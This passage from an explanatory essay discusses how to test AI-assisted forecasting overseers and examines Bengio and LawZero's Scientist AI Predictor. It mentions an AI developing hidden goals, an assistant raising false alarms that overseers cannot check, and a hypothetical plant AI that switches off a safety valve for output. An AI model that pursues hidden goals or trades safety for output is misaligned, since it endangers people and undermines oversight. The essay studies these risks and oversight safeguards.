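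In such a test, people could record their own forecasts before consulting an assistant from another developer. The researchers could also plant known errors and count how many of them people find, although *Counting the Bandages* warns that planted errors can make checkers look better than they are.

AI-assisted people are probably the better class on questions that resolve, because bets then show whether the assistant's objections were right. The overseers have to judge the objections themselves on other questions. Christiano warns in *Returning to ARC* that people may be unable to tell whether an AI assistant has found a real threat or is raising a false alarm.

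### Accurate forecasts and harmful aims

An AI that forecasts well could make other AI systems safer even if nobody fully understands it. It might predict harm that every human has missed, including harm from a plan to build a more powerful AI. Bengio compares the ideal predictor to the laws of physics, which let us predict what will happen but have no preference about it. *AI Safety* presents such a predictor as one of several overlapping safeguards, so the others can still catch a harmful action if the predictor fails.

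LawZero says its safety argument covers only the risk that the Predictor develops hidden goals of its own, not deliberate misuse by people or one-off honest mistakes. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that critics doubt whether the approach would be as sound in practice and whether it can catch up with the leading AI systems in time to matter.

A more basic objection is that accurate forecasts do not determine what an AI tries to achieve. Suppose two AI systems run identical chemical plants, and both correctly forecast that switching off a safety valve will raise output by 5% and carry a 1% risk of an explosion. One leaves the valve on and the other switches it off. Nobody can profit by betting against either system's forecasts, so both would pass a test of efficiency. If anything, better forecasts make the second system more effective at pursuing output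 at the expense of safety.

Supporters of Scientist AI can reply that in their design the Predictor would only report the 1% risk, not choose what to do. A separate rule would keep the valve on if people had set the limit below 1%. But how well that rule works depends on its definition of harm and its limit, and no forecast can supply either. Bengio says society should decide both, preferably through democracy.
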